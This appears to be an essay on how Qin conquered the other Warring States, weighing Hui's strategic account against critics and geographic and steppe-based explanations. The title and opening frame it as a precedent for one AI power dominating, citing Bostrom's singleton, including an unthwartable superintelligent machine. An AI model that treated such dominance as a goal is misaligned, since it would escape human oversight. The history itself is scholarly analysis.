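# Qin's Conquest of the Warring States as a Precedent for a Single Dominant AI Power

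## How Qin conquered six rival states

Qin was one of seven large states that ruled most of ancient China in the fourth and third centuries BC. It lay in the far west, behind mountains, and for a long time it was not the strongest. Between 230 and 221 BC its armies conquered the other six states, which ended a system of competing states that had lasted more than four centuries. Qin's king, Zheng, then took the title of First Emperor.

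Qin's conquest raises the question of whether competition among many powers can end in rule by one. The same question now applies to the competition among states and companies to build advanced AI.

A multipolar order has several powers able to resist one another, while a unipolar order has one that the rest cannot resist. *What is a Singleton?* (2005), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines a stronger concept, the singleton, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton need not be a tyranny, since a democratic world republic would count, as would a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody else could thwart.

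Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because of a historical trend toward larger political units. People lived in bands, then chiefdoms, then city-states, then nation states, and now they also have regional alliances and international bodies. If that trend continues far enough, it leads to a single unit. Bostrom does not mention Qin. Its conquest looks like a good example of the trend, but the Qin empire would not meet his definition of a singleton, because it had independent neighbours and could not put down the revolts that destroyed it within fifteen years.

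### Three centuries of failed bids

The states grew out of fiefs under the kings of the Zhou dynasty. In 771 BC a disastrous attack by tribal peoples ended the kings' military and political dominance, and the lords beneath them gradually became independent rulers. The kings kept a ritual rank that almost nobody else dared to claim, but it gave them no power to stop a war. As late as 334 BC a Zhou king sent sacrificial meat to the ruler of Qin as a mark of favour (Pines 2005, *Biases and Their Sources*). When a king of Qi later tried to claim the Zhou title of Son of Heaven, even his weakest neighbours refused to recognise it.

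The political scientist Victoria Tin-bor Hui dates the system of independent states from 656 BC (*Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, 2004), though historians more often date it from 770 BC. In 656, Qi gathered a northern alliance against Chu, a large southern state that was pushing towards the central plain. The war was the first to involve most of the major powers.

Power struggles at home soon weakened Qi. Jin took over from Qi in resisting Chu and checked its advance in 632 BC. The Jin and Chu camps remained rivals until they made peace in 546. Wu, Chu's south-eastern neighbour, captured the Chu capital in 506 but overreached, and its neighbour Yue conquered it in 473. In 453 three of Jin's ruling clans split the state into Han, Wei and Zhao. Historians often start the Warring States period, the last part of the system, with that partition.

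Wei was the first state to dominate the Warring States period. By 356 BC its king had forced Han, Zhao and several smaller states into a league under his direction. Eno (2010) writes in *The Warring States Period (453-221)* that the other rulers remembered what Jin had been able to do from the same position and would not let Wei rebuild that position. When Wei attacked Zhao and later Han, Qi intervened and defeated it both times. In 340 BC Chu came to Wei's rescue, although the two were great enemies, because Qi would have become too strong if it had destroyed Wei. Qi's own bid for dominance ended in 284 BC, when an alliance crushed it.

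The major states remaining in the fourth century were Qin in the west, Chu in the south, Qi in the east, Yan in the north-east, and Han, Wei and Zhao between them. In earlier centuries a large army had ten or twenty thousand men around a core of noble charioteers. The Warring States fielded peasant infantry, eventually in the hundreds of thousands, and used them to annex land, whereas earlier states had mostly fought to gain allies. Each annexation removed a buffer between the major states.

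An army of that kind needs peasants whom the ruler can count, tax and call up without asking a local nobleman. Most of the major states moved toward this direct control, with Qin going furthest and Chu probably least far.

### Shang Yang's reforms

Qin was weak at first, having lost large tracts of land west of the Yellow River to Wei between 419 and 385 BC. Lord Xiao, who came to the throne in 361, invited advisers from abroad to tell him how to restore the state. One of them was Gongsun Yang, later known as Shang Yang, a member of the ruling house of the tiny state of Wey who had failed to find a career in Wei. He won the argument against the court's conservatives in 359, according to *Shang Yang and The Book of Lord Shang* (Pines, 2024), and his reforms began in 356.

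Qin's officials started by registering every family and putting families into groups of five or ten. If one member of a group broke the law, the state punished the whole group. Neighbours therefore did much of the watching, so the court did not have to pay for a large force of inspectors.

The court divided Qin into counties and appointed a magistrate to govern each one. It chose magistrates for their ability and could dismiss them. Nobles kept the income from their estates but lost most of their say in government. Hui describes a chain of command that ran from prefecture to county to township to village, and down to the individual household.

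Qin granted land to all registered men and then took almost everything they produced above subsistence. Hui cites an estimate of nearly two-thirds of a household's output, but adds that historians have no systematic analysis of the total burden. A second wave of reforms broke up large families, which could become centres of local influence. Married sons had to set up their own households, and a family with two unmarried adult sons paid double tax. Eno thinks farmers gained at first, at the nobles' expense. Later, merchants with cash bought out poorer farmers, because the new laws allowed the sale of land.

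The same men served in the army. Qin introduced universal conscription alongside an elite professional force, and it punished desertion, surrender and even defeat with penalties including torture and death. Civilian law was just as harsh, and people who sheltered a criminal faced being cut in two. Shang Yang applied the law to high courtiers as well as commoners, which won him some grudging admiration. He banished even those who praised his laws, because he did not want subjects judging the government at all.

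Pines regards the system of rewards as the boldest part of the programme. Shang Yang replaced aristocratic rank with a ladder of ranks, eventually twenty, open to most men whatever their birth. Men earned the lowest eight in war, above all by cutting off enemy heads, or bought them with grain. A rank brought privileges such as the right to farm a certain amount of land, slaves to help work it, and the chance to buy off some punishments. An heir normally received a rank one or two steps below his father's, so a family that stopped earning merit fell in rank. The practice was still in use a century after Shang Yang's death. In 238 BC King Zheng's troops put down a revolt by Lao Ai, his mother's lover, and cut off several hundred heads, for which the troops all received a rank, according to the annals translated in *The Grand Scribe's Records* (2026).

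Little of this was original. Hui traces it to the "rich country and strong army" programmes of earlier contenders, especially Wei, where a ruler had openly recruited foreign talent as state policy some eighty years before Lord Xiao. The encyclopedia article *Shang Yang* adds that Qin adopted the law code of Li Kui, a former minister in Wei, with a new rule that punished anyone who failed to report a known crime as severely as the criminal. Qin's advantage came from applying all these measures thoroughly and keeping them in place. Lord Xiao's son had Shang Yang killed in 338 BC but kept his laws.

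### How good the sources are

Most of this history comes from Sima Qian, a court historian of the Han dynasty, which succeeded Qin. He wrote around 100 BC, more than a century after the conquest. His *Records of the Historian* is the only surviving narrative of roughly two and a half centuries before the Han.

Pines has checked Sima Qian's account of Qin against tombs and inscriptions, with mixed results. Sima Qian describes early Qin as a remote, half-barbarian place that its neighbours shunned, but Qin's nobles followed Zhou burial rules as strictly as anyone, and inscriptions record visits by Zhou kings that his history leaves out. Pines suspects that someone at the Qin court rewrote the state's past to make the reforms look necessary, and that this misled Sima Qian, who relied on Qin's records. He grants that this is speculation. The archaeology does support Sima Qian on the reforms themselves,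 since the old aristocratic sets of ritual bronzes almost disappear from Qin graves from the fourth century BC.

How much Shang Yang himself contributed is less certain. Some of the reforms probably began before he arrived, and many matured only after his death. The *Book of Lord Shang* had several authors, and one chapter refers to events almost eighty years after he died, though Pines dates most of the datable chapters to his lifetime or the generation after. *Lord Shang* (Brooks 2010) notes that the *Bamboo Annals*, a chronicle independent of Qin and compiled in Wei not long after Shang Yang's death, mention him three times.

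The speeches that ministers supposedly gave their kings are the least reliable part of the record. Many come from *Intrigues of the Warring States*, a collection that scholars now regard as something like a textbook in clever argument for ambitious courtiers. The sequence of wars and the outcome are much better established.

### From slow gains to swift conquest

The reforms made Qin more aggressive. By Hui's count, Qin started 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers between 656 and 357 BC (7 per cent), and 51 of the 95 between 356 and 221 BC (54 per cent).

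For most of that time, Qin expanded piece by piece. Distance made it hard for a western state to conquer eastward, so Qin took nearby land, turned it into a base, and attacked the next piece from there. In 316 BC it went south and colonised Ba and Shu, in the fertile Sichuan basin, according to ChinaX's *Forging a Unified Empire*. By 257 it held about half of the Warring States' territory. The other states formed alliances against it, but the last effective one broke up in 247.

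In 236 BC Qin switched to rapid conquest. The king's adviser Li Si argued that the other states already obeyed Qin as if they were its own districts, and that Qin was now strong enough to conquer them. He warned that if Qin kept to its slow pace, they might recover and form another alliance, and then even a king as able as Qin's would fail. He wanted Qin to use its large lead before it shrank. The wording of his argument comes from later texts and may not be his, but the reasoning fits what Qin did next.

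Qin sent bribes along with its armies to prevent a last-minute alliance. Han and Wei had already shrunk to the size of single prefectures, and Chu and Zhao had lost about half their land. Han fell in 230 BC, Zhao in 228 and Wei in 225. Chu required a much larger campaign. Sima Qian writes that the general Wang Jian asked for 600,000 men and received them, a figure that Singh accepts in *The Dragon and the Eagle*. A textbook from UEN Pressbooks gives a more cautious estimate of more than 100,000 on each side in these campaigns. Chu fell in 223, Yan in 222 and Qi in 221. Eno dates the end of Yan to 226, when Qin took its capital, but the king held out further east for another four years. The states in Qin's path mobilised men, women and teenagers, but fought without allies.

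A conqueror who cannot govern what he takes will usually lose it. Qin governed the defeated states by turning them into new prefectures and counties. Hui explains how it could do so on such a scale with an idea from Machiavelli and Max Weber, that a state run by impersonal offices is easier to take over whole than one run through the personal authority of many lords. The conqueror of a bureaucratic state can replace the people at the top and keep the offices, whereas in a feudal kingdom he has to deal with every lord and his followers. Qin's rivals had all built bureaucratic administrations in order to survive, though less centralised ones than Qin's, and these reforms also made them easier to absorb.

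### The fall of Qin and the Han restoration

After conquering the rival states, the First Emperor expanded on several frontiers at once, and the costs soon exceeded the gains. His subjects owed military service, forced labour, a land tax and a head tax. In Hui's account, people who obeyed now faced hard labour, hunger or death, so they had little to lose by rebelling.

The First Emperor's death gave rebels an opening. It is usually dated to 210 BC, as in Schlager Group's *The Qin Empire*. Hui's article gives 209 BC, which is better taken as the year the revolts broke out. These spread across the empire, and the dynasty collapsed in 206 BC.

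Jia Yi, an early Han writer, blamed Qin's fall on the First Emperor's cruelty and deceit, and later generations mostly agreed. But Han authors were not neutral. Qin was their only earlier example of imperial rule, and they attacked or defended its policies to argue about their own government's.

The Han founder, Liu Bang, was born a peasant and had secured Qin's surrender. His dynasty ruled from Qin's old heartland and kept many of its institutions, and Hui thinks the First Emperor's administrative system made the empire much easier to reunite. Historians separately debate how far geography, the steppe and shared ideas explain why unity then lasted. Scheidel (2007) estimates in *From the ‘Great Convergence’ to the ‘First Great Divergence’* that two thousand years ago the Han and Rome together ruled perhaps half of the world's population.

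## Hui's explanation: strategy and the failure of alliances

Qin's victory is hard to reconcile with the best-known theory of how states compete. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1979 that states which want to survive, and have no government above them, tend to resist a would-be dominator by forming alliances or building up their own strength. This resistance, which scholars call balancing, should hold back any state that pulls ahead. Robert Gilpin described another check on expansion. A growing empire fights farther from home and has to govern more people who resent it, so at some point each new conquest costs more than it brings in. Waltz cited the Warring States as evidence that competition looks much the same everywhere, although that system ended when Qin conquered all the other states.

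Hui accepts that both checks exist and thinks they explain the failed bids by Chu, Wu, Wei and Qi rather well. But she objects that theorists took Europe, where every bid failed, as the normal case, and so studied the forces that stop a dominator while neglecting the ones that help it. In her 2004 article and her 2005 book, *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe*, she argues that the outcome depends on a contest of strategies, which either side can win.

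### How a dominator can beat both checks

Balancing against the dominator is a heavy burden, and it protects a state's neighbours whether or not they help, so each neighbour is tempted to leave the fighting to others. It can also declare neutrality, give up land for peace, or join the stronger side in the hope of sharing the spoils. People at the time called the policy of uniting the weaker states against Qin hezong, the "vertical" alliance. The opposing policy, lianheng or "horizontal", drew states to Qin's side one at a time to break such alliances.

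Deceit makes it easier to divide enemies, since a false promise can split an alliance without the loss of land or men. Brutality makes it harder for a defeated state to recover, which is why Qin's armies slaughtered defeated troops in large numbers.

Hui gives most weight to what she calls self-strengthening reforms, which build the state's own administration so that it can raise armies, collect taxes and recruit officials. Shang Yang's programme is her main example. These reforms give a state more soldiers, but they also weaken both checks. A state that can fight alone does not have to share its gains with allies or worry that they will desert. And if it has enough officials to collect taxes and conscript soldiers in a conquered province, the province helps pay for the next war, so costs need not outrun gains as Gilpin expected, and a small lead can grow into a large one.

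A state under pressure can also raise men and money by hiring mercenaries, borrowing, and selling public offices. This is quicker than reform, but it leaves the government with debts, unreliable troops and corrupt officials. Hui calls these measures self-weakening expedients and makes them central to her explanation of Europe.

### Why the alliances against Qin failed

In 341 BC Qin took advantage of Wei's crushing defeat by Qi and invaded Wei. Qin's commander was not sure he could win a direct battle, so he invited Wei's commander to peace talks and seized him. Qin then took territory with very little fighting. Wei had been much stronger than Qin until then, and Hui dates the reversal from this episode.

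Statesmen began to promote hezong in the 330s and 320s, but the six states it was supposed to unite went on attacking one another for land. Qin was also not obviously the main danger, because Qi had replaced Wei as the leading power and Qin did not catch up with Qi until 288.

In 312 Qi and Chu, both still stronger than Qin, had an alliance. Qin's king offered Chu's king 600 li of territory to break it (a li is about half a kilometre). Chu broke it, but Qin handed over only 6 li. The furious king of Chu launched two poorly planned campaigns against Qin. He lost both, and Chu lost 600 li of its own land and two cities, while Qi did nothing to help. Historians disagree about whether 600 li meant 600 square li or a block 600 li on a side, which would be 600 times as large. The neat numbers also suggest that someone embellished the story. Chu's defeat and Qi's failure to help matter more to Hui's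 argument than the exact terms of the offer.

Qin next exploited the fear of Qi. In 284 it joined an alliance that devastated Qi, and in Hui's reading Qin became the unmistakable threat only then. By that time the states that might have stopped it mostly no longer could. Qin had destroyed the elite troops of Han and Wei in 293, and in 279 it took the western half of Chu. Qi withdrew into isolation.

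Zhao could still have resisted. It had reformed its army and created an independent cavalry in 307, but it used its new strength to conquer the medium-sized state of Zhongshan and expand in the north. When Qin was preparing to invade Chu in 279, it asked Zhao for peace to avoid an attack from behind, and Zhao agreed. Zhao fought Qin only when Qin invaded it in 262. It held out for two years, until Qin bribed high officials at the Zhao court to have the army's able commander dismissed. Zhao then suffered a crushing defeat in 260.

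Most of the losing states had tried parts of Qin's reform programme earlier, but a state that keeps losing land and soldiers is badly placed to rebuild its government on Qin's model. Han and Wei became so demoralised that they ceded territory without fighting. The philosopher Han Fei, who lived through the last decades of the period, had no faith in either submitting to Qin or rescuing weak neighbours. He thought the first policy lost a state its land piece by piece and the second wore it out.

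Even so, an alliance beat Qin in 247 BC and drove its army back to the Yellow River. It was the only alliance against Qin with a single commander, a general from Wei. Qin bribed officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king of Wei dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved.

The stories of 260 and 247 have the same plot, in which a corrupt court removes the one general who could have won. Much of this history reached us through collections used to teach courtiers clever statecraft, so the bribes are less certain than the defeats.

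### What the war counts can show

Hui supports the episodes with her count of great-power wars. Qin won 47 of the 51 it started after its reforms and three of the five in which it was the target. The other states responded to the 51 wars with only eight alliances. Qin defeated or dissolved five of them, and the other three beat Qin but not badly enough to stop its rise. In 27 of the period's 95 great-power wars, the other six states attacked one another. That figure is probably too low, because the count leaves out wars between states that had already lost great-power status.

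These numbers are good evidence that Qin became aggressive, usually won, and rarely faced joint resistance, but much weaker evidence of why. A state that chooses when to attack will pick enemies that are weak, isolated or busy elsewhere, so a high rate of victory does not show whether Qin won through clever diplomacy or plain strength. Alliances may have been rare because Qin's neighbours were greedy or frightened, because Qin deceived them, or because they thought it was taking too little to be worth a war. A count also gives a border campaign the same weight as one that destroys an army. To show that balancing was unusually weak in China, one would want the same ratio of wars to allied responses for Louis XIV or Napoleon.

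There is some wider evidence that balancing often fails. Hui's later chapter, *How Tilly's State Formation Paradigm is Revolutionizing the Study of Chinese State-making*, cites a comparative study edited by Stuart Kaufman, Richard Little and William Wohlforth, which found weak balancing against hegemony in all eight historical systems it covered. This is strong evidence against Waltz, but it gives less support to Hui's own explanation. If balancing is usually weak, its weakness in China needs no special cause, and Europe is the case that needs explaining.

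### Why Europe went the other way

Hui thinks European history could have looked more like China's. In 1445 Charles VII of France set up the first standing army in Europe and raised taxes steeply. But his infantry were still mercenaries, and he kept selling public offices. When his successors invaded Italy in 1494, they relied on these easier methods, and their Habsburg rivals did the same.

Mercenaries were a problem partly because their commanders presented bills every month, while tax revenue came in slowly over the year. Unpaid troops mutinied, and their commanders sometimes surrendered to the enemy. Kings borrowed to cover the gap, and lenders who doubted they would be repaid demanded the right to collect and keep taxes for years ahead. Each war therefore left the crown with less income for the next one. Kings also could not take back the offices they had sold without paying enormous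 compensation. France and the Habsburgs could beat weaker neighbours but could rarely hold what they conquered, and the historian Paul Kennedy compared them to two exhausted boxers clinging to each other.

European rulers were also less ruthless, at least with one another. They plotted and assassinated, but they seldom broke agreements openly and did not massacre beaten armies. Hui notes that they used brutal methods on colonial populations. She suggests that within Europe, a ruler who depended on allies could not risk slaughtering the troops of a state whose help he might soon need.

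Prussia and Russia, which had less debt and had sold fewer government offices, began to build stronger administrations in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. The French Revolution then brought direct rule, universal conscription and a national tax system to France, the largest power on the continent. In Hui's view, Napoleon was on the verge of unifying Europe by conquest by 1810, as Qin had unified China.

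Hui argues that Napoleon failed largely because France's reforms came so late. Qin had improved on methods its neighbours already used, so for decades it did not look especially alarming, whereas revolutionary France was a visible threat to everyone. The states Napoleon conquered had less developed administrations than those Qin conquered, which made them harder to absorb. He had also inherited crippling debts, and he needed allies. Because he let defeated soldiers live, those disbanded in Spain could become guerrillas, and Prussia, Austria and Russia could rebuild their armies and turn on him. Britain, which had much better public credit, could pay his allies to change sides.

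Hui illustrates the difference with two armies of the same size. Napoleon took 600,000 men to Russia in 1812, half of them supplied by allies. Qin sent 600,000 against Chu and raised them all from its own population. France had about 25 million people, while the Warring States together had about 20 million. If the figures are right, Qin's army in this one campaign equalled 3 per cent of the population of all the Warring States.

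The contrast between the sizes of Qin's and Napoleon's armies is very uncertain, given the doubts about Sima Qian's figure for the Qin army. France was also fighting in Spain in 1812, so the army in Russia was not its whole war effort. The contrast over allies is more secure, since Napoleon's allies turned against him and Qin did not need any for its final conquests.

### Is strategy a cause or a description of the winner?

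Gilpin's simpler explanation for Qin's success was that military advances had come to favour attack over defence. Hui replies that it is hard to believe weapons without gunpowder favoured conquest while sophisticated artillery favoured defence. This is not conclusive, because better guns can help defenders behind walls. A stronger reply is that Wei and Qi had much the same weapons as Qin and their bids failed, so weapons might help explain why the system could be conquered, but not why Qin was the state that conquered it.

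The political scientist Qi Haixia asks in *Balancing in Ancient China* why other states balanced effectively against the states of Wei and Qi but not against Qin. She argues that even the Warring States had a norm against violently annexing a great power, though a great power could annex a middling state or force another great power to cede cities. Wei and Qi broke the norm and met fierce resistance. Qin took land in pieces until it was too strong to stop, and it befriended distant states while attacking nearby ones. She also thinks the resistance lacked a steady organiser, the role Britain played against Napoleon. The state of Qi was well placed to fill it, but its near-destruction in 284 turned it neutral.

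This fits Hui's account of how Qin divided its enemies, but it puts more emphasis on Qin's restraint. Qin could deceive kings and slaughter armies and still provoke only half-hearted resistance, as long as it didn't destroy the other great powers. Sparing those states may have helped Qin more than its ruthlessness did.

The evidence for the norm is thin, however. Qi Haixia codes eleven balancing efforts between 353 and 241 BC. All three against Wei and Qi followed the violent annexation of a large state, and all three succeeded. Of the eight against Qin, four succeeded, though Hui counts only three defeats of Qin by alliances. The norm made no difference among those eight, since one of two succeeded when Qin had violently annexed a large state and three of six succeeded when it had not. The successes also differed in their effects, because the coalitions against Wei and Qi ended those states'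 dominance, while the ones against Qin only delayed Qin's.

Qi Haixia also complains that Hui's distinction between the two kinds of reform "seems to confuse cause and effect". One could call a state's policies strengthening because it won, and then say that it won because of them. The sociologist Dingxin Zhao makes a similar case in much more detail in *在西方比较历史方法的阴影下* ("In the shadow of the Western comparative-historical method"), a 2006 review of Hui's book.

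His best example is Britain. Its kings had to share power with parliament, and it relied on money to fight its wars, which should make it self-weakening in Hui's terms. Yet Britain repeatedly beat a more centralised France and built a worldwide empire. Hui counts British public credit as self-strengthening because the state built its own machinery to raise money directly from the population instead of depending on middlemen. That distinction is fair, and one can apply it before knowing who won. But the labels still leave much room for interpretation, since borrowing counts as a weakness for France and the Habsburgs and a strength for Britain. The theory needs a firm rule for telling harmful borrowing from helpful borrowing in advance.

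Zhao also denies that Chinese states started out differently from European ones. Early in the system, during the Spring and Autumn period, rulers gave newly conquered land to nobles. This strengthened the nobles at the state's expense and led to the break-up of Jin. This is a serious problem for Hui's account, in which the Chinese states strengthened themselves from the beginning. If Chinese rulers began with self-weakening habits and later abandoned them, she needs to explain why European rulers took so much longer to do the same.

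Zhao finds the reason in society more than in anyone's choice of policy. He imagines Louis XIV reading Shang Yang and deciding to carry out his programme in France. Shang Yang faced only an aristocracy in decline, but Louis would have faced the nobles, the Church and a wealthy middle class. Europe's independent trading cities had grown up before its wars intensified, so rulers who were too weak to conscript their subjects could find money to hire soldiers, which worked well for a while. Hui leaves the origin of Europe's expedients to her book, where she gives an answer close to Zhao's, tracing them to the growth of trade before the state system formed. On that account, strategy was an intermediate cause that depended heavily on earlier economic history.

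Hui's comparison with Europe also has a problem of method. The two systems, two thousand years apart, differ in many ways, and Zhao argues that many theories will fit a single difference in outcome. This weakens her account of China less. The Warring States had broadly similar societies and borrowed reforms from one another, so differences in policy more plausibly explain why Qin beat its neighbours than why China unified and Europe did not.

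If strategy was a real cause of Qin's victory, better choices by its enemies should have been able to change the result, at least for a time. Hui thinks they could have done so until about 247. The combined strength of the six states no longer matched Qin's from 257, yet an alliance under a single commander still beat it in 247. Hui regards unification as more or less inevitable only after that commander was dismissed. He might not have changed the outcome had he stayed, because Qin had recovered from every earlier defeat by an alliance. But Li Si reportedly feared another alliance about a decade later, which suggests that the outcome did not yet look settled from inside Qin.

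## Explanations from geography, the steppe and shared ideas

Hui mainly explains why Qin won in 221 BC. That leaves open why China kept returning to unity after its empires collapsed, while Europe never again had an empire on Rome's scale. An answer to one question may do little to explain the other, though people often treat them as the same. Qin's deception of Chu in 312 BC cannot explain why the Sui dynasty reunited China nine hundred years later, and a landscape that suits a single empire does not explain why Qin founded it rather than Chu or Qi.

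### Why Rome did not return

In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel examines whether empires return after they collapse, not why Qin won. He thinks the fall of Rome needs no special explanation, because all empires eventually break up, but he finds it surprising that no similar empire followed it in Europe. Rome ruled more than 80 per cent of Europe's population, and no later power ruled more than about 20 per cent. In East Asia, India and the Middle East, large early empires usually had large successors.

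*Escape from Rome*, a Marginal Revolution blog post about Scheidel's book, quotes some of his figures. East Asia had a unipolar or hegemonic system for 68 per cent of the years from 220 BC to 1875, while Europe had a balanced system for 98 per cent of the years from 1500 to 2000. The periods differ greatly in length, though Scheidel adds that the European pattern holds for any time after Rome's decline. The East Asian count also begins the year after Qin's final victory, so it leaves out the Warring States. Starting in 656 BC and treating the extra years as balanced lowers the East Asian share to about 56 per cent.

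The result also depends on what counts as hegemony. A stricter test counts only the years when a single government ruled China. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2020) gives 1,142 such years out of 2,132 between 221 BC and 1911, or 54 per cent. On any of these counts, China was united far more often than Europe, but it also spent many centuries divided.

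The comparative study edited by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, which Hui cites on the weakness of balancing, surveyed more than forty state systems over 7,500 years. According to a blog post from Oxford University Press (2019), it found balanced and unbalanced outcomes about equally common, with Europe as the exception.

The deepest causes Scheidel identifies are geographical. Europe has an indented coast and mountain ranges that separate its main regions, while northern China has a huge, fertile flood plain. He gives even more weight to the steppe, the belt of grassland that runs from Manchuria to what is now Romania. Its nomads were superb cavalry and could retreat where no farming state could follow. China lay next to the steppe and so had good reason to pool its defences, whereas western Europe was much farther away.

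Politics then reinforced geography. Chinese dynasties could rebuild their land tax system after each collapse, but Rome's tax system gradually disappeared in the west. European kings also lost military power to landed nobles and religious authority to the Church. Scheidel's term "polycentrism" covers division both among states and among groups within each state. Koyama (2021) explains in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions* that, besides defeating rival armies, a would-be emperor had to create a tax system from scratch, destroy the local nobilities, crush the independent cities and subdue the Church. This is close to Dingxin Zhao's objection that Louis XIV could not have carried out Shang Yang's programme.

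Scheidel considers seven occasions, from the eastern empire's reconquests in the sixth century to the wars of Louis XIV and Napoleon, and finds none where a small change to history would plausibly have produced a second Rome. Hui disagrees, and thinks Napoleon came close. Neither can settle the disagreement by argument alone, because it depends on a judgment about which changes count as small.

Scheidel's account of how Rome rose is much closer to Hui's account of Qin. Koyama estimates that Rome had about 5 per cent of its population under arms in 225 BC, when settled farming societies normally had less than 1 per cent. Among organised states, Scheidel finds such intense mobilisation only in Greek city-states and Warring States China. So he too thinks that how a state mobilised its people mattered a great deal in building a first empire.

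Scheidel also claims that political division was the most important precondition for Europe's later wealth. Thinkers who faced persecution in one state could move to another. Governments paid for ocean voyages to get ahead of their rivals, whereas China's Ming court launched enormous fleets in the early fifteenth century and scrapped the programme when its preferences changed. Scheidel argues that all the leading explanations of modern growth, including colonies, science and representative government, depend on the fact that no single empire ruled Europe.

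Koyama finds this fairly persuasive but says that nobody can yet measure how much division mattered. The benefits were slow to arrive, since much of western Europe lagged behind the most advanced Asian societies for centuries. In *The Great Escape*, Turchin (2020) agrees that competition between states drove innovation but is not convinced that the division of power inside them was important.

### One severe threat or several weaker ones

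Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018) turn the steppe argument into a mathematical model in *Unified China and Divided Europe*. They take the number of states as given and ask whether those states can pay for their own defence. They do not try to explain how any state came to rule.

The model treats a continent as a line one unit long, with people spread evenly along it. Invaders can come from one end or from both, and they do less damage the farther in they get. Each state chooses a capital, collects taxes and pays for an army. An army of strength *M* has only *M* − β*t*² left at distance *t* from the capital, where β measures how quickly distance weakens it. If too many people go unprotected, they revolt.

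When a severe threat comes from only one end of a continent, a single empire can survive where a pair of states would break up. The exposed state in the pair has to hold off the invader while competing with the neighbour behind it, and the cost may ruin it. A single empire could put its capital in the same place and field the same army, but pay for that army with taxes from the whole continent.

If threats come from both ends of the continent, distance puts an empire at a disadvantage. An army based in the middle loses β/4 of its strength on the way to either frontier, while two armies, each based a quarter of the way in, lose only β/16 each. When β is large, as it was with premodern transport, two states can defend the continent with fewer resources than one.

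Ko and colleagues tested this on China using counts of nomadic attacks for each decade from 220 BC to AD 1839. One additional attack is associated with a chance of unity that is 1.2 percentage points lower in the same decade and about 2 points higher in the next. The net gain is small, but because unity tends to persist, it builds up in the long run to 6.3 points for each additional attack per decade. A method that allows attacks and unity to influence each other gives 8.3 points. These effects are large, since China suffered about 2.5 attacks a decade on average.

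The data start just after Qin's victory, so they cannot show that nomads helped cause it. A link between nomads and empire is plausible for the later dynasties, but it is hard to tell which caused the other. Turchin thinks the influence runs both ways, because a rich empire gives nomads a reason to unite and extort it.

The European half of the argument has less support. Counts of European states exist only by century, so Ko and colleagues could not repeat their test for Europe. They rely on examples such as the Carolingian empire, which struggled against Vikings, Magyars and Muslims on different fronts. The Viking and Muslim threats receded after the eleventh century, yet Europe stayed divided. By then the nobles, cities and Church in Scheidel's account probably did more than any invader to keep it that way.

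In the model, each arrangement also has drawbacks. Rival states waste resources by arming against one another even when no outsider threatens them. But they usually protect more of the continent than an empire would, and the failure of one need not bring down the rest. Ko and colleagues use estimates that, before 1750, five wars in China killed more than five million people each, compared with two in Europe. Such death tolls are highly speculative.

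### Simulating the map

Jared Diamond made the best-known argument from terrain in 1997, that mountains, forests and an indented coast had "fractured" Europe while China's core lay open. Critics replied that China is more mountainous than Europe. A third of China proper lies above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6 per cent of Europe. Hui also points out that the territory Qin conquered had its own mountain and river barriers.

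Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues think the location of mountains matters more than how mountainous a region is. China's mountains lie mostly in the south and west, leaving a large plain open in the north, while Europe's separate several regions of similar size. To test this, they divided Europe, Asia and North Africa into 28,822 hexagons, each with a radius of about a day's walk. Their simulation starts in 1000 BC with every hexagon as an independent state and runs in five-year steps to AD 1500.

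Hexagons with better farmland fight more often, and a state's strength is the total productivity of its land. When states *i* and *j* go to war, the chance that *i* wins is

*Yᵢ* / [(*Yᵢ* + *Yⱼ*)(1 + *B*)]

where *Y* is a state's strength and *B* measures how far terrain and climate hinder conquest. On easy ground *B* is close to 0, and two equal states each have about a one-in-two chance. In very rugged country *B* is 2, so each has a one-in-six chance and two wars in three end without a conquest. The winner takes one hexagon at a time. Border hexagons sometimes break away.

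Across thirty runs of the model, China consistently moved towards rule by one state and Europe stayed divided. When the researchers removed every barrier of terrain, climate and sea, China still united first, because its best farmland lies close together, but Europe followed a few centuries later. When they kept the barriers and made all land equally productive, the results hardly changed. China lost its head start only when they made both changes, so in this model either the barriers or the distribution of farmland alone can make China unite before Europe. Adding the steppe made China unite slightly faster and changed little else.

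This is good evidence that China was easier to unite than Europe, but the simulation is less informative about Qin. Its index of concentration equals 1 when a single state holds all the land, and for China it passes 0.5 only around AD 500, about seven centuries after Qin's conquest. This is partly because the index covers all of China proper, and Qin and the early Han did not control much of the south. Even so, Qin seems to have conquered its rivals faster than geography alone would suggest.

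Turchin objects that the simulated empires start in the wrong place. In the 2020 version of the study, only one of 49 began near Xian, in Qin's home region, although more real unifications started there than anywhere else. In the 2022 revision, the basic model still starts every Chinese empire in the central plain, the lower Yangtze or the middle Yangtze, which was Chu's old heartland. Qin's home region becomes a starting point only when the researchers add the steppe and the soft, fertile loess soil of the north-west. That partly answers Turchin, but the basic model would still have predicted unification by one of the states Qin conquered.

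Turchin rejects the argument from terrain altogether. Seas can connect regions as well as divide them, and the Mediterranean connected Rome's empire. Mountains cut Qin's homeland off from the rest of China, and some Chinese historians think this made it a good base for conquest. If they are right, a barrier that protects a state from its neighbours may also help it to conquer them.

The simulated states form no alliances and carry out no reforms, because strategic choices would have made the model too demanding to run. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues expect that such choices would strengthen their result. Europe had several centres that could combine against a dominant state, but they suggest that in China weaker states would have joined the strongest because resistance was futile. They cite the third century AD, when two southern kingdoms could not hold out against the north. The Warring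 States fit this explanation less well, since coalitions ended the dominance of Wei and Qi, and one defeated Qin as late as 247 BC.

### The steppe before and after 221 BC

Turchin accepts Scheidel's argument about the steppe, which draws partly on Turchin's own work. He describes a feedback in which nomad raids push farming states to grow, and richer farming states push nomads to form larger confederations, until there are "mirror empires" on both sides of the frontier. As evidence, he notes that all but one of China's unifications began in the north or north-west, in areas with poorer farmland than the Yangtze delta.

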